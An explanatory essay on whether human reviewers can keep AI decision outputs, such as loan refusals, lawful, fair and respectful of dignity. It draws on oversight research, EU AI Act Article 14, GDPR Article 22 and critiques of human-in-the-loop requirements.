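# Can human oversight keep AI outputs within social standards and human dignity?

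## What human oversight is asked to do and by what standards outputs are judged

Human oversight means that people monitor an artificial intelligence (AI) system and can intervene in its operation or outputs. Lawmakers, writers of ethics guidelines and companies rely on it to keep AI systems from harming people, including through mistakes and unlawful, unfair or degrading treatment. Researchers disagree about whether people can do this job, partly because they have different ideas of what the job is.

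Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications. For one applicant, the system produces a credit score and a one-word recommendation, "refuse". An employee who can see the score and the applicant's file must decide whether to follow the recommendation. The employee is a reviewer, someone who checks an AI output and may accept, change or reject it. An output is anything a system produces for someone to use, such as a score, recommendation, decision, text or action.

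A bank that promises "a human reviews every decision" has not said what the employee checks. The bank's risk department will care whether the score is accurate, and its lawyers will care whether the refusal is lawful. The applicant will want to know whether the refusal is fair, and perhaps also whether the bank has treated them with respect or merely processed them. An employee who can judge one of these well may be unable to judge another.

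### When the reviewer acts

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight as any supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence what the system does or what follows from it. That person might step in while the system runs, reverse a faulty decision or adjust the system's settings. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, use a stricter definition, under which oversight must be deliberate. An organisation has to appoint and train somebody for it, so an employee who happens to look at refusals now and then would not qualify. They consider oversight effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe.

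The bank could give its employee this role at several points. It could hold back every refusal letter until the employee signs. It could send the letters automatically and let the employee watch the decisions as they are made, with the power to stop one or halt the system. Or it could involve the employee only once an applicant complains.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the required signature to a gate and the power to stop to a switch. No refusal goes out without the signature, whereas the switch changes something only if somebody uses it. Engineers often call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". A well-known scale of automation levels treats them as neighbouring steps. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. Baum and Laux think the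 scale obscures a difference in kind, because at the second level the machine can proceed without any response from the human.

For Baum and Laux, an overseer stands outside the process and corrects it, so an employee who must click "approve" on every file is part of the process and does not become its overseer by clicking. The same person can hold both roles, but the roles conflict, since it is hard to keep a critical distance from work one is helping to carry out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) uses the word more loosely, treating the human in the loop as a common form of oversight with roots in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described the human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a gradual move to the human on the loop. The looser usage is more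 convenient, and the loan employee counts as an overseer under it. But Baum and Laux are right that the employee's signature does not prove that anyone checked the file.

Timing also matters. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, concentrates on oversight of running systems in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) because a person can then still intervene before the output takes effect. The review can happen days after the system produces an output, as long as the output has not yet taken effect. If the bank collects a week's refusals and an employee reviews them on Friday before any letter is sent, the employee can still intervene.

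However, it can be hard to say when an output takes effect. Baum and Laux mention a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. If the score almost entirely determines the outcome, the decision may already have been made by the time an employee sees it.

Review after a complaint comes later still, and it happens only if the applicant notices that something is wrong and objects, which is unlikely if they don't know that a system scored them. The EDPS observes that people do not always know that an automated system has made a decision about them, and it wants organisations to explain such decisions clearly enough for people to challenge them.

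### One file or many

All three arrangements can be forms of case review, in which the reviewer checks outputs one at a time. System-level review looks for patterns across many outputs. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, while a system designer monitors whether the tool's performance drifts over many patients and retrains it if necessary. System-level reviewers often work from records. In the setting that *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) studies, for example, tutors read the logs of students' conversations with an AI system and give feedback on its answers.

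Some faults show up only in the pattern. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, give an example from hiring. The company that supplies a selection system promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three of the women and four of the men for interview. The rates are 0.30 and 0.40, and the ratio between them is

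0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75,

which falls below the promised 0.80. (Computer scientists call this figure the demographic parity ratio; a value of 1 means equal rates.) A reviewer who read the twenty files one by one might find each decision defensible and never suspect anything. On the other hand, with numbers this small the ratio is a fragile piece of evidence. One more invitation to a woman would have brought it to exactly 1.

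Reviewing aggregate performance also cannot replace reviewing individual cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that approving each decision gives the strongest control but is slow and turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows, while reviewing aggregate performance copes with volume but detects harm to an individual late. It recommends combining the two according to what is at stake, with a person approving each decision that is above a certain value or affects vulnerable people.

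Somebody also has to decide which outputs the reviewer sees. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on this routing, not just on appointing competent reviewers. If the bank sends its employee only the applications with middling scores, an applicant whom the system wrongly places at the very bottom gets no review, however skilled the employee is.

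### Accurate, lawful, fair

Of the things the employee could check, accuracy stands apart because it is a matter of fact. Either applicants with a given score fail to repay about as often as the system predicts, or they do not, and the bank can count. (It can count only among people to whom it lent money. If it refuses this applicant, nobody will ever find out whether they would have repaid.)

Lawfulness, fairness and respect involve normative standards, which concern how things ought to be. An output can meet the factual standard and fail a normative one. Suppose people in a certain district default more often than average. A system that marks down everyone who lives there may predict quite well, but a resident who has paid every bill on time may still have a serious grievance. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat inaccuracy and unfairness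 as two types of error that a reviewer might detect, but they note that someone has to choose the standard of fairness before anyone can say whether a reviewer has spotted unfairness.

Some of the normative standards that apply to the loan are laws, such as the EU's ban on discrimination on grounds like sex, ethnic origin or disability. Others are professional rules; a lender's code of conduct might require staff to consider whether a borrower can afford the repayments. Others are unwritten norms that a community shares. Many people would think it shabby of a bank to hold a dead man's debts against his widow, even if the law allowed it. Together these make up the social standards by which a community judges conduct. Under the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, which ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines* summarises, a system should be ethical as well as lawful.

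Most standards come without a clear threshold, which makes the employee's job harder. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives no specific guidance on which kinds or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable. In their hiring example, the supplier chose the 80% threshold itself. They argue that this choice does not bind the reviewer, who has to consider EU non-discrimination law instead. That law has so far relied more on context and judges' intuition than on statistics, so the supplier, the employer and a court might each judge the figure of 0.75 differently. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that for an important part of reviewers' work, there is no stable "true outcome" to measure them against.

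Respect includes respect for human dignity, the status of every person as someone whom others may not treat as a mere object or number. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights opens with it: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." According to the official explanations, reproduced on the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's page *Article 1*, dignity is both a right in itself and the real basis of the other fundamental rights, and public bodies must respect it even when they restrict another right. Eurac Research's *The 1st of all EU-r rights* reads the article as a ban on turning people into instruments or objects. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that a thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but a being with dignity has no equivalent.

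The international lawyer Ozlem Ulgen lists the approval of credit applications by algorithm among the uses of AI that bear on human dignity, alongside the assessment of bail risk and the selection of targets in war. For Ulgen, dignity includes respectful treatment that leaves people's autonomy and capacity to reason intact. This standard is hard for a reviewer of outputs to apply, because whether a loan refusal is respectful depends in large part on how the bank reached it and what the applicant can do about it.

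### Why people get the task

The case for involving people rests on abilities that machines appear to lack. Sterz and colleagues report the hope that people are better than AI systems at bringing ethical considerations and social norms into a decision and at judging single or unusual cases. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find three links between oversight and fairness in the literature: people can correct a system's errors and biases, answer for its decisions, and bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances.

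These links require different things of the loan employee. Correcting errors requires skill at finding them, but answering for the decision requires only that others can hold the employee to account, which they can do even if the employee didn't understand the decision at all. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the ability to prevent it.

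The appeal to empathy is the most distinctive of the three. Corrêa and colleagues imagine a teacher whose student keeps failing. A system that applies a fixed rule records the failures, but the teacher talks to the student and learns of an undiagnosed illness or of younger siblings who need care. The loan applicant might have a similar story, such as a year of low income spent nursing a dying parent. An employee who knows this can see that the bad year predicts little about the next one. But the employee has to learn of it first, and a file with a score attached may not contain it. Attention to circumstances can also conflict with another idea of fairness that Corrêa and colleagues describe, that people with the same attributes should receive similar treatment. An applicant with the same record but a less sympathetic reviewer could fairly complain of unequal treatment.

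Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often introduce AI systems because they expect them to decide better than human experts, and then appoint those same fallible humans to supervise them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar observation about industrial automation in 1983, in a passage the EDPS quotes. She argued that an operator cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions are "acceptable".

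### What the file leaves out

The loan employee is in roughly that position, seeing the output but not what produced it. Suppose the file shows two missed payments and a postcode in a poor district with a large ethnic minority. The system may have given the low score because of the missed payments or because of the postcode, which would then be a proxy feature, an innocent-looking input that stands in for a protected one such as ethnicity. The screen looks the same either way, but the refusal might be lawful in the first case and discriminatory in the second.

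The employee could ignore the system and assess the file afresh. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, explains that a reviewer can find an error in a general-purpose AI system's analysis only by already knowing the right analysis or working it out independently, so the automation saves little effort. The paper gives a more favourable account of narrow tools, where people add context that the tool lacks and weigh its known strengths and weaknesses. A credit score is a narrow tool, so the problem is less severe for the employee. But a fresh assessment would show only whether *a* refusal is justifiable, not whether the system had refused for a discriminatory reason or was doing the same to hundreds of other applicants.

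Writers on oversight respond to this difficulty in four main ways. Sterz and colleagues hold that oversight can work if reviewers have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct and the right intentions, and they judge the AI Act's oversight duties by these conditions. Critics, notably the scholar Ben Green, reply that the evidence does not show that people can do this, and that a reviewer's presence can make a flawed system seem legitimate. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven build on the demand for "meaningful human control", which was first made about weapons. They argue that a system is under such control if it responds to the relevant human reasons and its actions can be traced to a person who understands both the system and their own responsibility. On the fourth view, dignity depends on how a decision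 is made as well as on the output, because the process itself can wrong the person concerned. The law professor Yuval Shany raises a related worry, that existing human rights law cannot fully capture the "black boxes" and lack of humanity of AI systems.

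## The view that oversight works when the reviewer has the right powers and knowledge

Sterz and colleagues are confident in human oversight under certain conditions. They accept that the evidence on reviewers is mixed, since people have followed faulty outputs and overruled sound ones. But an employee with ten seconds per file, or with no authority to change a decision, had no real chance of succeeding, so their failures are weak evidence about what a reviewer with enough time and authority could do. Sterz and colleagues therefore ask first what a reviewer needs, and then whether a particular arrangement provides it.

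Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, including risks to fundamental rights. Suppose a bank's system is about to refuse somebody a loan because of their ethnicity. The employee reviewing the decision can reliably prevent this only if some action open to them would prevent it (causal power), they know about the danger and the remedy (epistemic access), they are able to carry the remedy out (self-control), and they want to (fitting intentions). Sterz and colleagues define a reviewer as effective if and only if all four conditions hold.

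### The loan employee under the four conditions

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much a reviewer needs depends on the job. Someone who works beside a factory robot might need a stop button, whereas someone reviewing a tool that assesses university applicants might only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems to the supplier. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The loan employee has only a pseudo-option if they can change "refuse" to "approve" on the screen but a manager routinely changes it back. An unattractive option still counts, so if the bank demands a two-page justification for every approval against the system's advice, the employee has causal power, although they may not use it much.

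Epistemic access means that the reviewer knows enough about the situation to act well. They need to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they could intervene, what would follow from each intervention and which result would be best. They don't need perfect knowledge, but the loan employee doesn't know enough about at least one risk, because the screen does not show whether the postcode drove the score.

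Sterz and colleagues briefly add that epistemic access may in some cases include knowledge of normative, social or cultural matters, which a reviewer would need to assess certain risks correctly. Reviewers who must keep outputs within social standards will usually need such knowledge. Suppose the applicant sends a fifth of their wages to relatives abroad every month, and the system treats the payments as a sign of financial trouble. An employee who knows that supporting one's parents is an ordinary duty in the applicant's community may read the payments as a sign of reliability, or at least not hold them against the applicant. A colleague with the same screen, powers and software training, but not this knowledge, may see nothing wrong with the refusal.

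Self-control means that the reviewer can choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep takes it away, but so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who watches over a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Three hundred loan files a day might have the same effect on the employee. (A dull afternoon seems a rather different thing from an epileptic seizure, which also counts as a loss of self-control here, and a bank would need quite different remedies for the two.)

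Finally, a reviewer with fitting intentions aims to reduce risks while giving proper weight to the interests of everyone affected. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use them to make the outcomes worse. A bank is more likely to face ordinary conflicts of interest. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates and guard against unfairness. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite candidates who look weaker, the two duties conflict. A loan employee whose bonus depends on a low default rate faces a similar conflict.

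These conditions can be met to different degrees, and "effective" means effective enough for the context. Sterz and colleagues do not try to determine how much is enough, but they list measures that should help or hinder. For example, the employee could form a view of the file before seeing the recommendation, because an earlier judgement tends to pull later ones towards it. Other measures could have either effect. Reviewers who must explain their decisions may take more care, but if they must report every override and doubt that they could justify it, they may stop overriding.

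### Effectiveness and responsibility

The conditions also connect effectiveness with blame. Drawing on common philosophical accounts, Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for something if and only if they have causal power over it, sufficient knowledge of their situation and control over their own conduct. These are three of the four conditions for effectiveness, which gives them a short formula:

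Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions.

An employee who knowingly lets a discriminatory refusal through is responsible for it but is not an effective overseer. A well-meaning employee who cannot find out what drove the score is neither effective nor, on this definition, responsible for failing to stop the discrimination. A bank that withholds the information cannot fairly blame the employee for not using it. If the bank also had the power, knowledge and control, it shares responsibility with the employee. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal definitions of responsibility may differ from theirs.

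The definition doesn't easily cover people who are ignorant through their own fault. An employee who approves a refusal without opening the file, because it is nearly lunchtime, doesn't know what is wrong with the decision, but most people would still blame them. The definition can account for this if it is applied to the earlier choice not to open the file, since the employee knew the file was there and could have read it. But then judging a reviewer's responsibility requires looking at more than what they knew when they approved the decision.

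### The organisation around the reviewer

Even an employee who met all four conditions would see one file at a time, and might never discover that the bank refuses women more often than men with similar records. Gaube and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the four conditions, say organisations often need to divide oversight among several people. They define oversight as a deliberate activity whose goal is to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The people involved monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it.

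Their framework separates the work from its supervision. At the bank, the task layer consists of assessing loan applications, the system that scores them, the staff who use the scores and the rules they lend under. The oversight layer has similar parts, but its task is to keep the lending from causing harm. Its staff might include a senior credit officer, and its technology might include a dashboard of refusal rates. Its organisation includes how much time the officer has and whom they can call.

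Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three levels:

- In real-time oversight, somebody corrects or stops single outputs before they do harm, as the loan employee is supposed to.
- In systemic oversight, somebody carries out system-level review and changes the system, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm.
- In compliance oversight, somebody enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer, for instance, might use patient reports to order the retraining of a model.

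People at each level follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and they can pass problems to another level. For example, the loan employee might notice that four nurses with irregular night-shift pay have received oddly low scores this week. The employee can approve the four loans but cannot repair the scoring. An analyst at the systemic level can check every applicant with irregular pay and ask the supplier to retrain the model.

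The framework is most helpful when the bank wants to know why something went wrong. Information about a risk may be unavailable, available but unnoticed, or noticed but misread. The screen might omit the weight the system gives the postcode, or show it in a submenu that nobody opens. Or the employee might see the weight but not know that most people in that district belong to one ethnic minority. A better interface would fix only some of these failures. Even an employee who understands the risk may fail to intervene, because they lack the authority, skill or willingness to act, or because acting takes more time than the bank allows.

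Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's role exposed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility, which is useful to know before a system goes into use. They did not measure whether fixing such gaps would help overseers catch more bad outputs.

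### Article 14 of the AI Act

European law reflects much of this view. The AI Act's main oversight duties cover high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring of individuals. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would postpone them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

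The provider must enable reviewers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. One concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | What it could mean for the loan employee |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation | The employee knows that the system predicts poorly for people with irregular incomes, and can notice when scores start to look odd |
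| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | The employee keeps in mind that the word "refuse" may sway them more than it should |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | The employee knows that a low score is an estimate of default risk and no verdict on the applicant's honesty |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The employee can approve the loan despite the recommendation |
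| (e) Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state | The employee can stop the automatic refusals, and pending applications wait for a person |

Sterz and colleagues match overriding and stopping the system to causal power and self-control, and understanding the system and its outputs to epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias is relevant to both epistemic access and self-control. Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (here, the bank), to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act has little that directly corresponds to fitting intentions, because the law regulates conduct. Sterz and colleagues point out that the Act's heavy penalties give people a strong incentive to comply. However, these penalties fall mainly on companies, and an employee with a bonus to protect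 may not think about them.

The correspondence is loose in other places too. Article 14(4) mentions understanding a system's output but not its input, and an employee who doesn't know that the system uses postcodes is unlikely to suspect that they are causing a problem. The requirement for a stop button is specific, but "understanding limitations" could mean anything from reading a leaflet to a year of study. Sterz and colleagues call the list a loose collection without much structural consistency. Technical standards should fill in some of the detail, but following them creates only a presumption that the oversight is adequate. In a dispute, a court would still have to decide whether the oversight was "effective", which the Act does not define.

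### How much human involvement counts

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), uses human involvement as a threshold. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with adequate safeguards, or to which the person has consented. If the loan employee's part in the refusal counts as human involvement, Article 22 does not apply. The bank therefore has a reason to include a person in the process even if that person achieves nothing.

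In guidelines that the Dutch data protection authority quotes in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), EU regulators warn that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". They call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, which are close to causal power and epistemic access.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the lender had made the decision, but the Court looked at how strongly the lender drew on the score. In Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, the test is whether the score was decisive for the final decision, which it can be even if the person responsible had formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a provider and a deployer could fulfil their oversight duties under the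 AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

The Court asked what actually determined the result, whereas the four conditions concern what a reviewer is able to do. Suppose the loan employee meets all four conditions and agrees with the system in 98 files out of 100 because the system is good. Sterz and colleagues would call this employee effective. A court that saw only the 98 agreements might suspect that the score had determined the decisions. It would need to know how the employee reached them, and the bank's records may not contain that information.

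The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it with rules that took effect in February 2026. These rules treat a decision as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, written before the bill became law, describes the change as a material relaxation. Organisations may make more decisions automatically, as long as the people affected can make representations, ask for meaningful human intervention and challenge the result.

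In the House of Lords, Clement-Jones (2025) objected that the bill did not clearly define "meaningful" involvement, so organisations would interpret it inconsistently. The government preferred to let a minister define it later by regulation, which Clement-Jones thought gave Parliament too little say over an important question of policy. The definition matters to the loan applicant because, somewhat perversely, more meaningful involvement by the employee leaves the applicant with fewer special rights, on the assumption that they have already had what those rights would give them.

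The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has applied the idea to hiring. It considers human involvement meaningful if staff make the final decision to progress or reject each candidate, and the rules on automated decisions then do not apply. Experts who helped design the scoring model do not count as human involvement, and reviewing only the highest-scoring candidates is not enough. By the same reasoning, a bank whose employee reviews only the applications with middling scores is still making automated decisions about the lowest-scoring applicants.

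The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argued that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", as Crick (2026) quotes in *Human rights in the loop*. The committee said a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must also have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. These requirements resemble the four conditions quite closely, though neither the committee nor Crick can make them law.

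The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, also looks beyond the reviewer. The committee objects that large technology companies can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often worse placed to identify risks. It calls for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The government had two months to reply, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed without any commitments.

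In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently shut some out when the low ratings persisted. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, the Dutch authority based its finding on "the complete absence of human intervention". The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber has appealed. Whether any human intervened is an easier question than whether the intervention was meaningful, so even if the fine stands, the case offers little guidance to a bank that does have an employee looking at the screen.

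### Awareness of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier focus on the most weakly worded item in Article 14, the requirement to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. As far as they know, this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It does not explicitly require anyone to reduce the bias.

Psychologists attribute automation bias to causes including tiredness, workload, task difficulty, poor training and screen design. It also matters whether reviewers have to answer for the outcome. The supplier of the bank's software controls the screen and the manual, while the bank controls the workload, the training and the working environment. Yet Article 14 puts the duty to enable awareness of the bias on the supplier alone. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that suppliers will treat this as merely a duty to notify. A supplier could add a banner that reads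 "Beware of automation bias" and do nothing more, and the bank could then double the number of files the employee reviews each day.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose a stricter reading. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that changes nothing should not satisfy it. The bank's duty to provide competent, trained and supported reviewers should extend to the causes of bias that the bank controls. This reading is plausible but would be hard to enforce. One bad decision rarely proves that a reviewer was biased, and re-enacting the review as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions or check the time stamps, where a record of four seconds per file would be fairly strong evidence of inadequate review.

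Reviewers can also rely on the system too little. A reviewer who has heard a great deal about automation bias may start to reject good recommendations, and an applicant whom the system rightly favoured may lose a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, instead of singling out one bias.

### Whether reviewers can meet the conditions

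A person who can prevent a harm, knows how to, is able to act and wants to act will usually prevent it. This is hard to dispute, partly because it predicts so little. Sterz and colleagues count a reviewer's knowledge as sufficient if it is enough to achieve the relevant objectives. If a well-meaning reviewer with a working override button misses a discriminatory refusal, a defender of the view can always reply that the reviewer did not know enough. Experiments can show how often reviewers meet the conditions, but they can hardly refute the view. How much confidence the view justifies therefore depends on the evidence that real organisations can put such reviewers in place. Sterz and colleagues leave much of that question to further research.

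One obstacle to oversight grows as systems improve. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. If the bank's system makes one serious error in every 500 files and the employee reviews 100 files a day, the employee will see about one such error a week, after several days of confirming that the system was right. Gaube and colleagues add that people are bad at passive monitoring over long periods, and that productivity targets often reward them for accepting outputs quickly.

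The bank could respond by giving the employee fewer, better-chosen files. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system proceeds alone if the set holds one answer, and a person chooses if it holds several. For certain tasks, researchers found that people and systems together were more accurate when the person had to choose from the set. But the method has to be calibrated on cases with known correct answers. The bank can collect these for repayment, but for fairness it would first have to decide what counts as fair.

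## The view that individual review gives false assurance

A law can require a bank to appoint a reviewer without ensuring that the reviewer does the job well. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, thinks lawmakers have largely ignored this difference. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Some stress that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green finds that these policies rest on the same unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

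### How a weak safeguard becomes a harmful one

Green's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. This condition protects people only if the overseer can notice when the algorithm fails and put the failure right.
3. The evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do this.
4. So the condition offers little protection, yet lawmakers and the public treat the algorithm as if it were under control.

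Green argues that this false assurance leads agencies to adopt flawed systems that they would otherwise have had to repair or abandon. It also means, in Green's view, that when a system does harm, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who should have caught the mistake.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges may use COMPAS in sentencing. This commercial tool estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The court called it "merely one tool available to a court" (quoted in *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) and noted that judges may reject parts of its assessment. But the freedom to reject a score helps the defendant only if the judge can tell which scores to reject.

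Crootof and colleagues also describe a Michigan system called MIDAS, which looked for fraud in unemployment claims. It sent questionnaires to the people it flagged, often to mailboxes they no longer checked. If they didn't answer, it began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no official involved. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% in cases that a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

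Defenders of review can fairly say that the reviewers seem to have stopped a great many false accusations, although the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the two figures don't measure the exact effect of review. But the settlement made human review the solution, and review did not solve the agency's problem, because 44 in 100 of its fraud accusations were still wrong.

Green's argument is weakest in the move from the third step to the fourth. Defenders of the four conditions can repeat that reviewers without time or authority prove little about reviewers who have both. Suppose that nine offices rush their reviewers and catch 10% of faulty outputs, while a tenth trains its reviewers, gives them time and catches 80%. The average is 17%. A lawmaker who wants to require review everywhere should worry about that average, but it doesn't show that the tenth office is wasting its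 money. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, accepts that the evidence for oversight is limited but argues that organisations could make it effective if they first decided what the reviewer is for and then designed the system, training and working conditions to suit. Green's own explanations leave room for this reply, since they include working conditions that an employer can change. He pointed out in the Financial Times that overseers are on a tight schedule and have many cases to deal with (Ford School, 2025).

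### Proof before deployment

Green's remedy partly answers the objection. He proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way of regulating government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show that empirical evidence supports the kind of human oversight it plans. It would then have to open this justification to public review and get a democratic body to approve it before adopting the algorithm.

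Suppose a city wants to score applicants for public housing and promises that caseworkers will check the scores. Under Green's proposal, the city would need evidence that caseworkers in such an arrangement catch bad scores. If they don't, the city must find another safeguard or give up the plan. An arrangement like the tenth office's would pass. So Green and the defenders of the four conditions disagree less about what good oversight is than about who has to prove that it exists and what happens in the meantime. Green has the stronger argument here, because the people whom a faulty system scores cannot run the test themselves.

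This remedy also has problems. A trial may overstate how well caseworkers review decisions, because those who know they are in a trial may be more alert than they will be six months later. If a reviewer's signature can make a flawed system look legitimate, a city council's vote can do so even more effectively. Green also writes about governments, and a private bank has no council to vote on its systems.

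American policy has so far mostly gone the other way. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is fast becoming the default answer, from the White House's policy framework to new state laws. Some of those laws also require impact assessments, which could produce part of the justification that Green wants.

European scholars have also looked for institutional safeguards. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that overseers are unreliable because they may lack competence or have harmful incentives. He derives six principles for human oversight from democracies, which earn trust partly by distrusting the people in power and limiting what they can do. The principles are justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence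 of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. At the bank, this might mean that the employee must give reasons, their appointment as reviewer ends after a year, a second employee also reviews each refusal, and the applicant can go to court.

Laux's principles operate while the system is in use, so they could catch a decline that Green's test before adoption would miss. How much a second reviewer adds depends on why the first one fails. If each employee misses 40% of faulty refusals, and they miss them independently, both will miss only

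0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16,

or 16%. But if they miss the same refusals because neither screen shows the influence of the postcode, the figure stays at 40% and the bank pays two salaries.

### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues, three American law professors, think regulators go wrong earlier, by never deciding what they want the person to do. Regulators notice something that machines do badly and add a human to compensate, as though the strengths of both would simply combine. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the engineers' phrase "men are better at, machines are better at". They list nine roles that a person in the loop might play, some more legitimate than others.

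| Role | What the loan employee would be there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix wrong scores, allow for unusual circumstances, counteract bias |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down |
| Justificatory | Give the applicant reasons for a refusal |
| Dignitary | Protect the applicant from being handled as an object |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks |
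| Friction | Slow the decisions down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job that would otherwise disappear |
| Interface | Connect the applicant with the system |

The evidence for Green's third step mainly concerns the corrective role. An employee who never catches a wrong score may still slow the bank down or explain a refusal to someone upset by it. This limits what Green's argument proves, but it also means that if the employee corrects nothing, the bank can say they were there for another purpose. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many people in the loop are now only stand-ins, and they want lawmakers to specify the role in advance so that someone can check whether the person fulfils it.

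### The operator who takes the blame

The accountability role can harm the person who fills it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" that protects the technological system by taking the blame for a failure over which they had little control.

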